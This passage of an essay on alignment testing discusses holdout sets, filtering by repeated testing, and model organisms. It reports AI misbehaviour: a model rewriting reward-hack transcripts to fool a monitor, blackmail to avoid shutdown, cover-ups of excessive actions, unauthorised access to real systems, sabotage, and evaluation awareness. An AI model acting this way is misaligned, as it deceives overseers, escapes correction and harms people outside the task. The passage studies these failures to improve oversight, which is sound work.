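| 10 | 50% | 19% | Practically 0% |

A model that passes on the first attempt is equally likely to be aligned in all three cases. As failures accumulate, a pass becomes more likely to be an error. A developer who keeps training models until one passes will end up with an aligned model 35% of the time in the middle case and 10% of the time in the last, the same as with no test. Anyone who reports that a model passed should therefore also report how many earlier models failed.

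The failures are useful evidence of which training methods to abandon. Dropping those methods is a better use of a good test than repeatedly drawing models from the same poor set of methods.

Budgets also limit how much filtering helps. If a developer can afford three independent runs, there is a 55% chance that no model passes. A model that fails has only about a 1% chance of being aligned. If the developer would deploy a failed model when none passes, the overall chance of deploying an aligned model is 23%, compared with 10% without the test. If the developer can afford only one run and will deploy the model regardless, the test makes no difference.

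### Developers who search

Developers revise a training method after each failure and rarely draw a new one at random. This feedback can lead them to a model that passes the alignment tests without being aligned, much as repeated revision made some of Smith's DNA programs worse.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment on how much feedback weakens a monitor. The monitor checks records of reinforcement learning for reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. It detected about 90% of the hacks attempted often enough for Anthropic to treat them as severe. One of the severe hacks it missed was stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it.

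Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of the detected hacks to make them harder to notice. With a single attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still rated every hack as severe. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks were no longer rated severe. Anthropic considers this second condition unrealistically adversarial because it does not train models against this monitor. Researchers who fix a failing model are not trying to fool the test, so the feedback they get from it probably does less harm. Still, the experiment shows that a monitor that is reliable against one attempt can become unreliable after many.

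Even a moderate loss of reliability matters. If searching raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 30%, a model that passes in the first example has a 25% chance of being aligned instead of 50%.

There is also evidence that searching against visible tests can produce real improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. For each one, it read the literature, proposed a method, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, trying to raise the model's scores on several safety benchmarks.

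The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the search had not used, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. So a search doesn't always exploit its tests. But all ten failures were well known and had public benchmarks, and the held-out tests measured the same failures, so the study can't show how such a search affects faults that nobody has written a test for.

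### Training that already rewards good behaviour

Another objection to keeping tests out of training is that ordinary training already uses many proxies for alignment. Developers reward models for honest answers and for refusing harmful requests, and few people would want them to stop. Training on one more test may make that test less informative, but it may also make more of the models aligned.

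The odds formula covers both effects if each term refers to models from the same kind of training. In the first example, aligned models are 9 times as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Suppose that training on the test cuts this ratio to 3. A pass still means a 50% chance of alignment if the training also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 25%. If the ratio falls to 1, the share has to rise to 50%. Training on the test also makes passes more common, so the developer discards fewer expensive runs. The argument for filtering therefore doesn't prove that training on a test is always worse. Training on the test may be a better choice early in training, when a model is too weak to circumvent it, but this is a conjecture.

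*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of training a model on cases like those in an alignment test. The test puts the model in fictional dilemmas, including one in which it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time, averaged over three such scenarios.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 records of similar dilemmas in which the assistant had not taken the harmful action. The rate of harmful actions fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the training records also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

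The next experiment instead used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data produced about the same score on the original test as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result for misbehaviour in the audit. A developer who compared these two models only on the original test would have found them about equal and needed the separate audit to choose between them.

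The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. While preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the model still took the harmful action 19% of the time. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such documents don't resemble the test at all. In a smaller model, their benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

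Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on them. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

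Training on test-like dilemmas raised the pass rate, with little sign that it improved alignment. Training on advice improved results on both the test and the audit, so it probably changed the model more broadly. However, the audit is also a proxy and covers a finite list of faults.

Good results of this kind may be hard to repeat. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. We can't tell from the fine-tuning data which values a model will adopt elsewhere, so held-out cases from that data may not distinguish the two models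 either.

### Error rates are rates over models

The 90% in the first example is a share of models, so to estimate it, a developer needs some models known to be aligned and others known to be misaligned. Testing one model on more prompts measures more precisely how it behaves on prompts of that kind, but it can't show how many misaligned models would behave well on all of them.

Suppose there are 20 misaligned models, each with a different fault, and the kind of prompt used in the test can trigger only 16 of the faults. The test will miss the other four models whether it has 1,000 prompts or 100,000. Adding more prompts of this kind helps only with faults that such prompts trigger, but only rarely.

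Researchers therefore train or instruct models to misbehave, then check whether an audit detects the misbehavior. They call these "model organisms", after the animals biologists use to study disease. The table shows results from the *Alignment Risk Update*. The methods and the standard for detection varied between exercises.

| Misaligned models | Detected | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose fault researchers had made hard to find | 1 of 1 | – |
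| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to behave in odd ways | 7 of 10 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 after realistic variants of normal training | 4 of 4 | Reviewers had milder concerns about all four |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to undermine Anthropic, but not to hide it | 3 of 3 | No alarm for either of two benign models |
| A model that adds bugs to code only after several sessions with the same memory file | 0 of 1 | – |

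These samples are too small to give useful error rates. With 7 detections in 10, the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from 40% to 89%, so misaligned models might pass anywhere from 11% to 60% of the time. Even if every aligned model passed, a pass could raise a 10% chance of alignment to 51% or only to 16%. By the rule of three, the developer would need to test about 30 misaligned models, and detect them all, to show with 95% confidence that the audit misses fewer than 10% of them.

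Comparison models matter just as much, because an audit that flagged every model would detect all the misaligned ones but be useless as a filter. With no false alarms in two benign models, the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate still extends to 66%. The 4 out of 4 result in the Sonnet 4 exercise is also less impressive than it looks, because a brief review found something concerning in the comparison models too, which Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them.

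Even a larger collection of deliberately misaligned models would not be a random sample of the misaligned models that training might produce by accident. Detection rates can differ enormously between kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's monitor for internal use flagged 97% of attempts at a hidden side task in one benchmark, but practically none of the attacks that used the best strategy found by a tester from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An average over convenient examples would hide that weakness.

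The detection rate is therefore worth recording separately for each kind and strength of fault. For instance, a developer could train models to flatter users in 5%, 20% and 50% of conversations and find the lowest rate that the audit detects. These models should come from the current generation where possible, since an audit that worked on Haiku 3.5 may fail on a much more capable model.

A model may also recognise a test or reason about it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites 43% as the share of audit transcripts in which Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice.

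### What an alignment holdout should contain

A gold holdout for alignment needs two collections. The first is a set of situations in which people have judged what each candidate model did. The second is a set of models with known faults, plus benign models for comparison, used to measure how reliable the judgements and audits are. A few hundred situations are enough to compare ordinary behaviour, but too few to bound how often rare failures occur.

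People should label the situations using a written description of the intended behaviour, and some of the labellers should be independent of the developer. All labellers need the full record of a model's actions as well as its final message. In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview took excessive measures to complete a task and then seemed to cover them up, which a labeller who read only the final message could miss. Long tasks for AI agents are expensive to prepare, so several labels for each may be worthwhile. A language model can judge further cases, with a separate correction for each candidate model.

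Anthropic relies more on models and employees. Claude models monitor training and score the automated audit. For the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in key settings, and chose a substantial minority of them without relying on a model's scores. They found few important problems that the models had missed. This reading is a check on the graders, but it covers only a small part of what they grade.

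Outside checks exist. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, among the alignment sections of a November system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's testing. METR's findings in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models address a different question, whether the models can speed up AI research.

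### Which situations to include

Part of the first collection should be a random sample of real use, such as OpenAI's replayed conversations. For an unreleased model, the developer can use records from an internal trial. Early versions of Mythos Preview showed their most concerning behaviour during complex internal work, not in Anthropic's evaluations.

The rest should be situations that are rare in ordinary use but where a fault would do serious harm, such as tasks with powerful permissions, obstacles that a model might break a rule to get past, and work that continues over several sessions. Some cases should start from a state that the candidate itself has produced, because demonstrations seldom include failures and recoveries. Leaving out a setting can hide a serious fault. The audit of the last model in the table missed a fault that depended on a memory file used across sessions, although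 Anthropic's monitor for internal use detected the behaviour.

Real incidents are especially valuable cases, but they can be hard to collect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic blamed weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It planned an independent review with METR.

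Anthropic had found the first three incidents with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. A developer who builds a holdout only from the results of an automated search will leave out failures that the search can't detect or doesn't cover. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain.

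### Keeping the holdout separate

The developer must not train on the holdout cases, close copies of them, or any reward from the people or programs that judge the holdout, and must not use the holdout to choose training data or settings.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a setup much like the usual split into training, validation and test data. Its audits and its monitoring of training and deployment serve as the test set. When researchers find a problem this way, they write a small fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use that as a validation set while they try fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. Anthropic also reports that it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment evaluations for training, a stricter rule than it followed for Sonnet 4.5.

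This arrangement fits the evidence from *Teaching Claude Why* well. It lets researchers learn from a failure without training on the test that exposed it. For example, when trial use of Mythos Preview revealed destructive workarounds, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised them in different settings. If later versions behave better in the original settings, the improvement must have carried over from the others.

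But the separation can fail by accident. A technical error let the reward programs read Mythos Preview's private reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. Rewards that depend on this reasoning may teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make the reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so developers should check the records of each training run to confirm the separation held.

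### Who may use the holdout, and when to replace it

Repeated feedback makes this holdout less reliable, as it does any other, so someone outside the training team should keep it and limit how often the team sees results from it. That person can also count the models that failed.

Anthropic's published rules on acting on test results cover how researchers respond to a failure, but do not limit how often they can check the results. For subtle alignment problems, researchers look for the root cause and apply a remedy only when they are confident that they understand it. They have deliberately left some behaviour alone, such as whistleblowing, because they had not done that analysis. This restraint limits how far they can search for a model that passes a test. But the company has assessed alignment during training since Claude 4, which gives researchers many opportunities to react to results.

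The study of automated researchers used something closer to a locked holdout. According to Anthropic, Claude never saw the final evaluations during its research, and a separate monitoring agent read every method before Claude could run it. A company could put similar restrictions on its human researchers.

Once researchers have used a test case to design a remedy, it should move to the validation set. Publication is also a reason to replace a case, because later models may be trained on text about it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on models whose main training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario.

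About a year after that scenario appeared, the same line of research produced new ones in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). New scenarios from the same researchers may share the old ones' blind spots, so a developer should also commission some from people who have not seen the earlier tests.

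The holdout also has to change when the model's work changes. Anthropic argues that the memory-file fault would do no harm in current internal use because nothing there triggers it, but acknowledges that a new tool could change this. The developer should therefore add cases that use the new tool to the holdout before giving the model access to it.
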